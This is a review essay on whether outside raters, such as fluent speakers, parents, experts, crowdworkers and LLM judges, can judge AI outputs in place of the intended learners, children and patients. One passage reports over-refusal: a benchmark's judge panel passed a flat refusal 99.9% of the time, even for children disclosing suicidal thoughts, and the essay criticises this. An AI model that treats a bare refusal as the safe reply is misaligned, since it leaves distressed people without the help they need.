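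More advanced learners may still be reasonable substitutes for beginners. *Word Complexity is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Gooding, Kochmar and colleagues, 2021) studied readers at different levels. According to *Japanese Lexical Complexity for Non-Native Readers* (Ide, Mita and colleagues, 2023), it showed that intermediate or advanced learners' judgments predict beginners' needs adequately, but not the other way round. Judgments from the intended group still gave the best predictions. These results come from the same data as the 2018 competition, so the imagined reader and the bonus may have affected them too.

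A learner's first language also matters. Ide and colleagues had 14 people with intermediate or better Japanese mark difficult words in news articles and government press conferences. About half had Chinese or Korean as their first language, both of which share many words of Chinese origin with Japanese. The table gives the average difficulty of words by origin, from 0 (easy) to 1 (very difficult). The averages are low because most words were easy for everyone.

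| Origin of the word | Chinese or Korean speakers | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Chinese | 0.004 | 0.062 |
| Other languages, mostly English | 0.071 | 0.007 |

Chinese and Korean speakers found words of Chinese origin almost the same difficulty as Japanese ones, while the other learners found them about six times as difficult. The groups also differed on words borrowed from other languages, which Ide and colleagues attributed to the Chinese and Korean speakers' weaker English rather than their first language. A system that replaced a word of Chinese origin with one borrowed from English would probably make the text harder for Chinese and Korean speakers and easier for the other learners.

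Agreement on difficulty was 0.32 among the Chinese and Korean speakers and 0.31 among the other learners, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers merged the groups, agreement fell to 0.19. Part of the difference between the groups' judgments may come from skill, because the Chinese and Korean speakers also reported reading Japanese better on average.

Difficulty ratings from one group of less fluent readers may not hold for another. For *A Dataset of Word-Complexity Judgements from Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Adults*, Alonzo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had 11 DHH adults rate 15,000 common English words that 11 second-language speakers had already rated. The DHH adults gave lower difficulty scores on average (2.2 compared with 2.7 on a six-point scale), but they may just have used the scale differently.

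The groups' ratings also depended differently on seven of nine word features, including length and syllable count. With 15,000 words, though, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. The result doesn't show how much worse a system for DHH readers would be if developers trained it on second-language speakers' ratings.

In *Features of lexical complexity*, North and Zampieri report sizeable differences between native and second-language speakers' difficulty scores for 940 English words. The scores came from three separate datasets, so differences in method could explain some of the gap.

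Native and non-native readers may be better substitutes for each other when researchers measure how they read instead of asking for their opinions. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared automatic readability scores with eye movements, such as how long people looked at words and how often they skipped them. The results were largely the same for native and non-native readers of English. Testing with native readers may therefore be enough to choose between readability formulas, even if those readers can't tell which words a particular learner will find hard.

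### Do the differences matter for newer models?

Few studies seem to have had learners and native speakers judge the same text from a current model, so it is unclear how large the gap is now. There are reasons to expect some of its causes to matter less than others.

In *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification with Error-based Human Assessment*, Wu and Arase (2024) compared a 2023 version of GPT-4 with an older system built for simplification. GPT-4 generally made fewer errors and preserved the meaning better, but it had trouble finding simpler words. If current models rarely write clumsy sentences, fluent raters will have less reason to underrate simplified text for its style. Word choice, which native speakers and learners disagree about, would then account for more of the difference between two good outputs.

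Wu and Arase's annotators marked places where a system had replaced a word with one that wasn't simpler. Whether a word is simpler depends on the reader. An English speaker may think "begin" is easier than "commence", but a French-speaking learner may recognise "commence" more readily because French has almost the same word.

Official vocabulary levels don't fully solve this problem. *Right at My Level* (2026) presents a method that uses language models to simplify text to a learner's level. The method assumes that learners know the words standard guidelines assign to their level. The paper warns that real vocabularies vary with a learner's goals, education and culture, and recommends that people review the simplified texts. But a native speaker who reviewed them against the same guidelines would also miss these differences.

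Rating simplified texts also assumes that the readers need simplification. *On the Ethical Considerations of Text Simplification* lists four simplification papers from 2021 that named audiences such as children, non-native speakers and people with dyslexia. Two used only automatic scores, and the other two added three or five human raters. One study found that keeping the difficult word and offering a choice of synonyms helped people with dyslexia most, though the paper notes that researchers often cite this study as evidence that simplification helps them. Raters can't discover this by choosing between two simplified texts, however well they know the readers.

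## Can adults judge AI outputs meant for children?

Adults are well placed to judge whether an AI's answer is safe for a child, because they know about dangers that a child may not recognise. They are less reliable at judging whether a child will understand or like the answer, and the best evidence for both is how children respond. Even so, researchers often evaluate AI for children without consulting children.

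### Why children rarely rate

Studies with children usually need a parent's consent as well as the child's own agreement. Children can't join Prolific, but researchers can reach them through parents on another crowd platform, CloudResearch Connect. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 parents in the United States this way, and each parent passed a second survey link to a child aged 11 to 15. This method reaches only children whose parents do online surveys, and the researchers can't easily tell whether a parent helped with the answers.

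Younger children need simpler questions. According to the review *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia* (2026), children as young as five can report reliably on their own quality of life if the questionnaire suits their age. Some questionnaires set a higher minimum age. *Psychometric evaluation of the EQ-5D-Y-3L in Ethiopian pediatric inpatients* (2025) describes the user guide for one of them, under which children answer for themselves from the age of eight and an adult answers for those aged four to seven.

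Children also can't rate as much as adults. In *eaSEL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-written activities for children, five adults each rated 59 activities on 11 measures. Each child in the study watched two short videos and did one activity in a 75-minute session.

Young children may also praise whatever an adult shows them. One seven-year-old in the eaSEL study began to name something he hadn't liked, then said he had liked everything. That is only one remark, and slightly older children can be quite critical. In *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), nine- and ten-year-olds rated AI tools, and one child gave the lowest creativity rating to an output that another had rated best.

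### Who judges in their place?

Three evaluations from 2026 show which adults stand in for children and what researchers ask them.

| Evaluation | Judges | What they judged | Children consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDBench | An expecting parent, a parent and a non-parent | Which of two answers is better for a child | None |
| KIDBench | A child psychologist and a reviewer trained in psychology | Whether the test questions and scoring criteria are sound, and which of two answers is better | None |
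| CAREBench | 30 parents | Whether an answer is acceptable, and which of two is better | None |
| CAREBench | A clinical psychologist | Whether answers about mental health and emotional dependence are acceptable | None |
| CAREBench | A child-safety practitioner | Whether the test prompts are plausible and harmful | None |
| CLARA | Educators | Which of two stories takes more advanced abilities to understand | None |

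*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces KIDBench, a benchmark that tests how models answer children aged 7 to 11. An LLM judge scores each answer on qualities such as safety and whether the language suits the age group. Three annotators later compared a model the researchers had trained for children with a strong general one. Each preferred the children's model in 53 to 56 of 90 pairs, but they agreed only moderately on individual pairs (a kappa of 0.45).

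For longer conversations, a language model played the child. Three people checked 100 of its questions and found 70 clearly childlike, 26 slightly off and four not childlike. So adults judged whether the questions sounded like a child's, as well as whether the answers were suitable for children.

When a question gave no sign that a child was asking, the LLM judge rated 88% of the answers as poorly matched to a child's stage of development. This may well be right, since the models had no reason to simplify. But Arif and colleagues didn't calibrate the judge's scores against experts' scores, and no child read the answers, so we can't tell from that figure how many answers a nine-year-old would fail to follow.

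*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 risky prompts, some from children in distress or attached to a chatbot and others from people trying to harm children. Parents first judged answers by their own standards rather than a formal policy. When two parents compared the same pairs of answers, they disagreed on 29.2% of 120 comparisons. They picked opposite winners in 17.5% of comparisons, and in the other disagreements one parent called a tie. One parent's preference is therefore an unreliable guide even to what other parents think.

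In *CLARA* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the educators' task was closer to judging comprehension. CLARA uses a language model to list the abilities a reader needs for a published story, such as following cause and effect or seeing another person's point of view, and estimates a suitable age from the list. Its rankings agreed with the educators' on 81% of 60 pairs of stories, compared with 58% for a standard readability formula.

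This is good evidence that the system judges stories as educators do. The other reference was publishers' age labels, and educators who hadn't seen the labels chose the same age group for 68% of stories and the same or a neighbouring group for 89%. But publishers and educators are adults, and they could share a mistaken idea of what six-year-olds find hard. Having six-year-olds retell the stories would be a better test.

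### Adults have the strongest claim on safety

Adults find some faults that a child could hardly be expected to notice. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or other relative might be harming the child. About a quarter of the answers recommended turning to a parent or relative without checking that this wasn't the person causing the harm. Someone who has worked on abuse cases would immediately see the danger in such an answer, even though a child might find it kind and easy to follow.

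Adults don't always agree on what a safe answer is, though, and software can fail to apply their standards. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues told their annotators that an answer is unacceptable if it doesn't redirect a child when it should, for instance to a crisis service. They then tuned a panel of three LLM judges to match the annotators' verdicts. To test the panel, they had it judge the same reply to every prompt: "Sorry, I cannot help with that request." The panel passed this reply 99.9% of the time, even though some of the prompts are from children who disclose suicidal thoughts.

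The panel failed a reply from Claude Fable 5 to a user with suicidal thoughts at three in the morning. The model had identified the crisis and offered a long list of ways to cope. One can reasonably object to that reply, since the user was treating the model as a substitute for professional help, but it is much harder to see why a bare refusal would be safer.

KIDBench's judge counts a refusal without guidance as a fault and flagged this in 84% of answers to self-harm questions that didn't indicate the user's age. A model that refused flatly would do badly on KIDBench but well on Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, which they designed to catch harmful help, leaving excessive refusal to other tests. Developers therefore shouldn't use that benchmark alone to decide how a model answers a distressed child.

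### Were the adults right about difficult words?

The eaSEL study is unusual because the researchers checked adults' doubts about comprehension with children. eaSEL uses GPT-4 to write activities about feelings and relationships for children aged five to eight, based on a video the children have just watched. Five parents rated the activities. They strongly agreed that the vocabulary was simple enough in 61% of their ratings, and that the sentences were in 64%, but they strongly agreed that the activities fitted the skill and the scene they were about in more than 90%.

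The parents picked out "determination", "mystery" and "succeeded" as words a young child might not grasp. They may have been partly following the instructions, which described complex words as technical jargon or words with more than three or four syllables. "Determination" has five, but "mystery" and "succeeded" have only three each, so for those two the parents were presumably using their own sense of what children know.

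Shen and colleagues kept the language as it was and tried the system with 20 children. All of them understood their activities without extra help from the researcher. Sixteen gave fairly full answers, such as a story about finding a toy shark at a swimming pool and returning it to its owner. The other four answered in only a few words but still addressed the question.

So the parents' worry that difficult words would get in the way was mostly unfounded for these children. But the study can't show that the parents were wrong about the words, because nobody asked the children what "determination" meant, and each child did only one activity, which may not have contained any of the three words.

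The activities also gave children plenty of help. One describes a cow that was "very determined" to build a nest though everyone told her she wasn't a bird. The child is then asked about a time they worked really hard to finish something, such as tying shoelaces or doing a puzzle. A child who had never heard "determined" could still answer. The app also read the text aloud as often as the child wanted. A parent who rates words one by one can easily miss how much the rest of the activity explains.

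The children may also have been easier to please than the intended users as a group. Fourteen of the 20 were seven or eight, and only one was five. Their parents worked at a large technology company, and most already talked with them about what they watched. A five-year-old from a different sort of home might have struggled with the same activity.

Shen and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar word can be useful, because children learn vocabulary from what they watch. But an output rated for simplicity loses points for every such word. Researchers could check whether a word is really a fault by asking the child to explain it before and after the activity.

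One parent objected to an activity that mentioned a character who didn't want a romantic relationship, writing that five-year-olds shouldn't be exposed to ideas like dating. This objection differed from the others because testing children's comprehension couldn't resolve it. A parent may have good reason to refuse an activity that a child understands perfectly well.

### What do children like and ask for?

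Kim and colleagues compared adolescents' and parents' preferences. Everyone read two conversations in which a chatbot comforts a student whose group ignored their ideas. In the "relational" version, the chatbot says it cares and is proud of the student. In the "transparent" version, it points out that AI has no feelings and gives similar advice in a more neutral tone.

| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents |
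|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Parents would have picked the same chatbot style as adolescents, but by a much smaller margin. Among those who chose one style over the other, 83% of adolescents and 65% of parents chose the relational one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the relational style leads by about 1.6 points among adolescents and 0.6 among parents. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. A forced choice between two answers would have hidden the 27 adolescents, almost a tenth, who wanted neither.

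The paper describes the question parents were asked both as a choice for their child and as a choice for their own lives, so some parents may not have been judging on their child's behalf. The transparent chatbot also spoke rather stiffly, referring to itself as "it", and adolescents may have disliked this stiffness more than the reminder that the chatbot had no feelings.

The adolescents' preference isn't evidence that the relational style is good for them. Those who chose it reported more stress and more anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9, on a scale where the average is 50) than those who chose the transparent style, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. Kim and colleagues suggest that such adolescents may be more likely to become emotionally reliant on a chatbot, though the study didn't measure reliance. A parent may notice this risk when a lonely 12-year-old doesn't.

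In a study by Dangol and colleagues, 37 children aged nine and ten tried AI tools for tasks such as homework, cooking and songwriting, then drew up their own criteria for judging the tools. The study took place over three class sessions at a US school in 2024. The table lists the children's most common criteria beside the closest equivalents that adults scored in the other studies.

| Children's criterion | Nearest adult measure |
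|---|---|
| Accuracy | KIDBench: avoids misleading content |
| Speed | None |
| Clarity | KIDBench: language suits the age; eaSEL: simple words and sentences |
| Creativity | None |
| Social and emotional engagement | KIDBench: supportive tone; CAREBench: doesn't deepen dependence |

Even when adults and children use the same criteria, they may look for different things. The eaSEL parents judged the difficulty of words and sentences, but the children complained about length. One found an answer hard to understand because it ran to six paragraphs, and another called long paragraphs "very intimidating". Six paragraphs of short, familiar words could therefore score well with adults and still be hard for a child to follow. On emotional engagement, children praised some qualities, such as a chatbot seeming "almost like a real person", that are close to what Krishna-Kumar and colleagues count as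 a risk.

The children cared about more than ease. One wanted a reminder of how to do long division rather than the answer to 457 ÷ 9, because getting the answer would be cheating. But their common criteria didn't include safety or keeping people in control, even though they had worried in the previous session that relying on AI would stop them learning. The tasks partly explain this, since a songwriting tool raises fewer safety questions than the prompts in KIDBench. Still, an evaluation using only these children's criteria would miss much of what the adult panels look for.

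### What do parents know about their own children?

Health researchers have often asked children and parents the same questions about the child's life, and the results give some idea of which matters adults judge well. The table shows how closely their answers agreed in three studies, measured by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS* (2026) included 105 pairs in Nepal, *Early intervention influences positively quality of life* (2015) included about 180, and *Sex differences in children's health status* (2021) included 239 in this age group.

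| Children | Physical | Emotional | Social | School |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With HIV, Nepal | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Born prematurely, aged nine | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Dutch schoolchildren, aged 8–12 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

In the first two studies, parents did best on physical health, much of which they can see, and badly on school, where they aren't present. The Dutch parents don't fit this pattern, as they did best on emotions and nearly as well on school. Some other results do fit it, such as those in *Health-related quality of life in children and adolescents* (2024), a study of brain injury in which parents and children agreed most often about whether the child could look after themselves and least often about pain.

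Parents are better at noticing a problem than at judging it precisely. In *Can parents reliably report burn scar quality on behalf of their child?* (2026), adults and children agreed 78% of the time on whether the child had a given complaint. In most disagreements, the adult reported a complaint that the child didn't have. The eaSEL parents may have done something similar when they flagged words that caused the children no visible trouble.

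But adults see more problems than children do in only some studies. *Is there a difference between child self-ratings and parent proxy-ratings* (2016), a review on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), includes 12 studies with overall scores. In eight of them, children rated their quality of life higher than their parents did, and the other four found no significant difference. In *Elementary School-Aged Children’s and Parents’ Report of Health-Related Quality of Life* (2023), however, parents rated younger children's quality of life higher than the children did. In *Agreement between child self-report and parent-proxy report for functioning* (2024), parents underestimated how much chronic pain interfered with their children's activities. Researchers therefore can't correct adults' ratings by assuming that adults always worry too much.

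These parents were also describing a child they had known for years. An annotator who decides which answer is "better for a child" usually has no particular child in mind, and may do worse. But the annotator can read the whole answer, while a parent can't feel the child's pain. This helps most in spotting faults that are visible in the text, such as dangerous advice, and least in predicting whether a particular seven-year-old would read as far as the third paragraph.

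## What goes wrong when lay people rate for specialists, or specialists for lay people?

Lay people can't check much of what matters in specialist work, so they tend to judge it by how it reads. Specialists find mistakes that lay people miss, but they can misjudge how an answer comes across to the lay reader it is for. Few studies have had both groups rate the same outputs. Most of those that did used text meant for the public, so there is better evidence on specialists as outside raters than on lay people in that role.

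### What lay raters can't check

Suppose an AI system summarises a patient's records for a surgeon and leaves out that the patient takes a blood thinner. A lay rater who sees only the summary can't know that anything is missing. A rater who also has the records may not realise that this drug matters more before an operation than the patient's nine other drugs.

Specialists also have norms for how their work should look. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians judged notes an AI tool had drafted from patients' visits. They agreed that a good note is accurate and concise, summarises instead of transcribing, and puts information in the right section. A lay rater might well prefer a longer note because it looks more thorough, and probably couldn't say which section a symptom belongs in.

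Even specialists can judge by appearance. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared literature reviews on topics in their own fields. The instructions warned them not to give too much weight to fluent writing, treat a large number of citations as full coverage, or accept generic remarks about future work as real suggestions. A lay rater would have had little besides these features to judge by. The researchers preferred the human draft in 77% of the human–AI comparisons that had a winner. No lay people took part, so we can't tell from the study how many of those results they would have reversed.

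Lay people sometimes favor text that is harder to read. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), they were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice when they didn't know who had written it. The model's advice averaged 72 on a readability index where higher scores mean harder text, compared with 57 for the lawyers' advice. The paper suggests that participants may have taken complexity for quality, though it didn't test this.

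LLM judges can overrate weak answers just as easily. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on a Polish legal exam. A human committee scored GPT-4.1's answers 29 points higher than those of a weaker model, Bielik. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct analysis, scored the best answers only five points higher than the worst and missed many of the legal weaknesses that the committee found.

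More specific criteria may help. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) gave graders a list of the issues each answer should cover. Two lawyers agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect), and the stronger models agreed with lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. The remaining errors were mostly lenient, as when a model accepted a legal concept that was similar to the right one. These models are now old, and newer ones may be stricter.

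There seems to be no good comparison of programmers' and lay people's ratings of code. In *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026), participants compared AI answers with accepted human answers to 363 questions about the languages engineers use to design chips. They found the AI answer more readable in 58% of cases and the human answer more readable in 35%. They judged separately whether the AI answer covered the core of the accepted one. A single score would combine these two judgments, but someone who can't read code could give an opinion only on readability.

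Selecting crowdworkers who say they are experts may not solve the problem. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't and 80.8% for students recruited locally. According to the paper, the likely reason is that the platform's "English language" category didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

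### The same health answers, rated by physicians and lay people

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison in medicine. The researchers took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors health questions, and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote them.

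The physicians saw clear differences between the three models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay participants rated all three about equally well, so a developer who had asked only them would have concluded that the choice of model hardly mattered.

The two groups answered different questions, however. The lay participants rated how easy each answer was to understand, how easy it was to act on and how much they trusted it. Three answers can be equally easy to understand and still differ in accuracy, so the lay ratings weren't necessarily wrong, except perhaps on how much to trust the weaker answers. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its scores for completeness.

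The ten lay participants were all students or graduates, with an average age of about 25. Older or less educated patients might have found bigger differences in how easy the answers were to follow.

### Dismissive or understanding?

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of experts, crowdworkers and language models, and it concerns emotional support. All three groups judged 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. People wrote all the replies. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own questions, for a total of 21 questions.

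In one of these datasets, workers on Prolific had practised supporting someone with a problem at work. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker read it as validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One reply began with the statement that we all wish things were different. The experts thought this dismissed the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers who commented on it, one agreed, and the other three saw validation, understanding or encouragement to say more.

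The 48% includes every conversation in which at least one crowdworker read a dismissive reply too generously, so it doesn't mean that crowdworkers were wrong half the time. Each conversation had between two and 11 crowdworkers, typically three. If every conversation had exactly three, judging independently, and each had a 20% chance of misreading a dismissive reply, the figure would be about the same.

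Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table gives the overall medians and the results for five of the 21 questions. The model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What they judged | Experts with each other | Model with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 questions (median) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
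| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Shows understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismisses the person's feelings | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The model usually matched the experts' ratings much better than the crowdworkers did, but it was almost as poor as the crowdworkers at recognising dismissive replies, which a developer of a support chatbot might most want to catch. Crowdworkers did better than the model at rating warmth, which is often clear from the wording.

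Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Three questions describe faults, so the crowdworkers must have been more generous on at least 15 of the other 18. In one dataset, crowdworkers with up to an hour of training still found a strong expression of understanding in 50% of conversations, compared with 20% for the experts. Averaging several crowdworkers' scores didn't bring them up to the experts' level of agreement.

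The comparison somewhat favours the model. Its prompt included three examples that the experts had scored, and it was compared with the median of three experts, which is easier to match than one expert's view. The experts also co-wrote the study, and one had trained with another, so they may agree more than experts usually do.

The experts were outside raters too, since the replies were for the people who had asked for support. In one dataset, those people had rated the replies themselves. On six of its nine questions, the crowdworkers' ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have been too polite to give low scores, which could explain some of the match. Even so, experts who judge replies by a theory of good support can predict poorly whether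 someone felt supported.

### Do therapists and the public like the same answers?

Specialists and the public largely agreed when they rated the same mental health answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply. For each question, they paired a therapist's answer with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists each rated both answers to three questions. The researchers didn't mention AI until the ratings were finished.

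Both groups rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support, respect, answering the question and overall liking, and the therapists also rated them more professionally acceptable. Either group would therefore have chosen the AI answers. The statistical evidence is weaker for the therapists, because only three of their 18 comparisons passed the study's strictest threshold, while all 15 of the public's did. The study had too few therapists for this to show that their preference was weaker.

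The therapists in the study had little chance to disagree with the public about safety, because the researchers had checked that none of the answers was harmful. The two groups might have differed more if some answers had been kind but dangerous.

The members of the public were rating answers to other people's questions, and 29% had never had therapy, so they weren't quite the target users. They also found the AI answers clearer, even though the therapists' answers scored as easier to read on a standard formula. They may have been responding to the AI's more positive tone or greater detail.

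Despite the good ratings, neither group was keen to rely on AI. About three quarters of the public said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model even for general mental health information.

Specialists' approval is harder to interpret when nobody reports what the intended readers thought. According to Stanford University (2026), 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law. They strongly preferred AI's answers to those of other professors, and flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often. This is good evidence that the answers were legally sound, but weaker evidence that students would learn from them, because a professor may not notice when an answer relies on a concept the course hasn't covered yet.

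### Do survey experts and respondents like the same questions?

Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, found a partial disagreement. They had GPT-4o draft survey statements about trust in government. Other instances of the model then simulated survey respondents, and the system revised the statements that seemed to cause problems. For example, it changed a statement that Congress acts in citizens' best interests to say that Congress consistently puts those interests above political agendas.

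Thirteen experts, who regularly worked with surveys, and 238 people on Prolific rated the drafts and revisions from 1 to 5. They also chose between the two versions side by side. The experts mostly chose the drafts, while the Prolific participants split about evenly.

| Average rating | Experts: draft | Experts: revision | Participants: draft | Participants: revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.61 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 2.86 |
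| Specificity | 2.98 | 2.72 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Relevance | 4.17 | 3.94 | 3.62 | 3.58 |
| Bias (lower is better) | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.50 | 3.48 |

Both groups found the drafts clearer than the revisions, though the experts saw about twice the difference. The experts also found the drafts more specific and less biased, so their ratings clearly favored the drafts. The participants found the drafts slightly less specific and did not think the revisions were more biased, so anyone relying on their ratings would have had to weigh a gain in clarity against a small loss in specificity.

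Some experts said that the revisions would be hard for the general public to read or answer, so they weren't simply applying their own taste. The Prolific participants couldn't really test this concern, because the researchers had recruited people with degrees in subjects such as politics and psychology. Respondents who left school at 16 might have sided with the experts. The experts also had more context than the Prolific participants, because they saw the unchanged statements as well. Asking ordinary respondents what they took each statement to mean would have been a better test than either group's ratings.

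### How physicians' rubrics work

Developers can have specialists write a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain, instead of asking them for an overall rating. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example in medicine. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with lay people and some with professionals. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

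Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer gains seven points if it says that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. It loses eight if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A language model, normally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is then:

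score = total points for the criteria met / total positive points available

A negative result counts as zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through an answer to a clinician whose patient has haemophilia and is still bleeding after treatment.

| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | 10 | No | 0 |
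| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | 8 | No | 0 |

The answer gets −3 of a possible 25 points, so it scores zero. A lay rater might have liked it because it recommends plausible treatments in an organised way, but a rater using the rubric can't overlook the missing call for help.

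Rubrics take specialists a lot of time. The 20 clinicians who judged AI-drafted notes typically spent 18 minutes on each case. At that pace, 5,000 cases would take 1,500 hours. The clinicians also found some kinds of clinical reasoning hard to turn into criteria.

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases that at least two physicians had graded and found disagreement in 22.5%. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing the harshest graders would help little. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases might therefore reduce disagreement.

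### What a rubric can't say about patients

A physician's rubric can show that an answer contains a fact, but not that a patient has understood it. "Antibiotics won't help with a cold" and "antibacterial agents lack efficacy in infections of viral aetiology" would both earn the seven points.

The second sentence could lose points under other HealthBench criteria, which cover whether an answer is easy for its intended user to understand and whether it suits a lay person or a professional. But physicians wrote these criteria too, so they reflect what physicians expect patients to follow. The automatic grader can't correct a mistaken expectation, because its developers checked its grades against physicians' grades. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated that check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' grades slightly better than physicians' grades agreed with each other, so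 the model's grades probably contain the same mistakes.

The clinicians' rubric in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has a similar limit. Clinicians use it to rate whether health information covers everything essential that an average user should "know and understand". They are the right people to decide what patients need to know, but only patients can show whether they have understood it.

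Rubrics may also reward answers for containing more than patients can absorb. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but 21.6% for completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs that physicians expect. Some of the omissions could be dangerous, but the summaries already averaged 283 words. Adding every missing caveat would raise the score while making them longer and perhaps harder to follow.

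*Faithful or Just Plausible?* provides a little evidence of this conflict. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay participants to understand. This finding is based on only 30 answers from one model, and the paper doesn't report the same pattern for the other two models.

Accuracy and clarity needn't conflict if the physician supplies the content and the patient judges the wording. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026), language models rewrote physicians' answers, and the rewrites scored close to the originals in meaning on an automatic measure. Patients consistently preferred the rewrites for clarity and tone. But the automatic measure can miss a changed dose, and the study only simulated its expert assessment, so real physicians would still need to check the rewrites.

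## What happens when mismatched ratings rank and train models?

Mismatched ratings can leave a ranking of a few models unchanged and still teach the wrong preferences to a model trained on them. Suppose target users compare two systems' answers to 100 questions and prefer system A's answer to 60 of them and system B's to the other 40. Outside raters pick the opposite winner on ten questions. If five of these reversals favor A and five favor B, A still wins by 60 to 40, and the ranking doesn't show that ten labels are wrong. If all ten favor B, the systems tie at 50 each.

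Reward models learn from individual choices, and researchers also check LLM judges against individual choices. Reversed choices that cancel out in a ranking can therefore still cause problems in either use.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much labels and rankings change when the raters change. Its main data came from MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Because the study compared experts with crowdworkers rather than target users with outsiders, it shows that the choice of raters can matter, but not how much outsiders differ from users.

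The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so an expert "majority" often depends on a rule for breaking ties. To avoid this, Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts' label (A, B or tie) differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these, and the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2%. But the six models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used.

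In MT-Bench, another public set with six models, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. The order of the models again didn't change.

Unanimous comparisons are probably easier than the rest, so the 9.2% may be too low for MultiPref as a whole. For all 10,461 comparisons, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Only one rule, which Jha included as a hypothetical, changed the order of the models.

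Some of the reversals would have happened even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences. Suppose 80% of each group prefer answer A. A pair of raters from either group has a 64% chance of agreeing on A and a 4% chance of agreeing on B. When the expert pair and the crowdworker pair are each unanimous, they will pick opposite winners 11% of the time by chance. MultiPref has only two people per group, which is too few to distinguish these chance reversals from a real difference between the groups.

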